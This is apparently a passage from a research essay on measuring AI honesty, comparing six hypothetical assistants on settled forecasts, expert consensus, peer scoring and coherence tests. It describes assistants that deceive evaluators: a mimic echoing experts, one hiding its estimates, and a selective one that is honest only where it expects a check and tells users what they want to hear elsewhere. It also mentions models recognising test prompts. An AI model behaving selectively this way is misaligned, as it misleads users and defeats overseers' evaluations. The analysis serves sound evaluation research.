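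Most substitutes for ground truth don't distinguish an honest assistant from one that simulates experts. The simulator is ideally suited to satisfying a panel of experts. It matches honest specialists in peer scoring, and its probabilities will be coherent if those of the judge it simulates are. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated probes to have the same difficulty, because a model's representation of someone else's knowledge has much the same structure as its own knowledge.

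*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that models can often judge whether their own answers are correct, and that larger models do this better. A model with this knowledge could become a direct translator, which reports what it knows, but training won't necessarily produce one. The paper proposes training a model on evaluators of varying quality, telling it which kind it faces, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal one. Since no evaluator in training is ideal, the model has to extrapolate, and it may answer as if for a slightly better human instead.

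Comparing forecasts with actual events is a more direct test. A simulator and a translator give different forecasts whenever events will prove the judges wrong, so questions with known outcomes can distinguish them if enough of those outcomes surprise the experts. This doesn't help with claims that are never settled, which are the ones that prompted the worry.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that detectors could support claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model doesn't believe it has a harmful goal", from a weak hope, that detectors add some evidence to other ways of auditing a model. They consider the strong hope well out of reach of current methods and the weak one plausible. The 2021 argument mainly threatens the strong hope, since a detector can still help an auditor even if a simulator would sometimes fool it.

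### Six assistants and four tests

The same difficulty affects whole records. Suppose that 30% of a large set of claims about alignment methods are true, and that the field has a prevailing view that is right about 80% of them, whether they are true or false. The expert panel votes with the prevailing view, and so do the specialists in the peer scoring. Six assistants answer:

- The ignorant assistant has no idea about anything, and honestly answers 50% to every question.
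- The base-rate assistant can tell good methods from bad ones, but always says 30%.
- The dogmatic assistant is certain that every method works, and says 100%.
- The mimic says 90% if the experts accept a claim and 10% if they reject it, whatever its own estimate.
- The copies are instances of one assistant that sincerely share a false assumption about which methods work. They say 90% for half the claims and 10% for the others, with no relation to the truth.
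- The selective assistant is well informed. Where it expects a check, it honestly says 90% or 10%, and those figures are calibrated. Elsewhere it tells users what they want to hear.

The table gives Brier scores for the first two tests. The peer score is Dasgupta and Ghosh's, which rewards agreement beyond chance, so higher is better. The copies are scored against one another and the rest against specialists. The last column gives the arbitrage profit when the scorer asks separately for the chances that a method fails, works partly or works fully. Zero is best.

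| Assistant | Honest? | Settled forecasts | Expert consensus | Peer score | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Base-rate | No | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogmatic | Yes | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| Mimic | No | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Copies | Yes | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Selective | Only where it expects a check | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0 |

The ignorant assistant is honest, but it is the only one that contradicts itself, because it gives 50% to each of three mutually exclusive outcomes, for a total of 150%. The dogmatic assistant avoids contradictions by being sure of one outcome, but that certainty also gives it the worst forecasts in the table.

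The base-rate assistant beats the ignorant one on settled forecasts even though it is hiding what it knows. It could have earned a better score, about 0.09, by reporting its estimates honestly. But the scorer sees only the 0.21, which an honest assistant that knew only the base rate would also get.

The mimic scores about 20 times better than the well-informed selective assistant on expert consensus, because the mimic predicts the panel's vote while the selective assistant predicts the truth. The mimic also has the second-best score in the table on settled forecasts, since the experts are usually right.

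The copies get the highest peer score because they always agree on the same claim and only half the time on different ones. They would score zero against the specialists. The copies would still get the highest peer score if they had learned to repeat a claim they believed was false.

The selective assistant scores best on settled forecasts, and an honest, well-informed assistant would get the same results across its whole row. Its dishonest answers are all on claims that nobody scores, so they can't affect the table. A scorer could extend the coherence test to those claims, but dishonest probabilities can be coherent. Peer scoring could also cover them, and might give the assistant a reason to be honest if it expected its peers to be honest.

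A second measurement of belief would catch only some of these assistants. The mimic gives the experts' opinion whether or not anyone pressures it, so it would count as honest on a test like MASK. The second measurement would catch the base-rate assistant only if a neutral question drew out its real estimates. The best way to catch the selective assistant is to ask it about the same claim twice, once where it expects a check and once where it doesn't, and compare the answers. This works only if it can't recognise the test. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written various MASK prompts, one of its most common guesses was an AI safety researcher.
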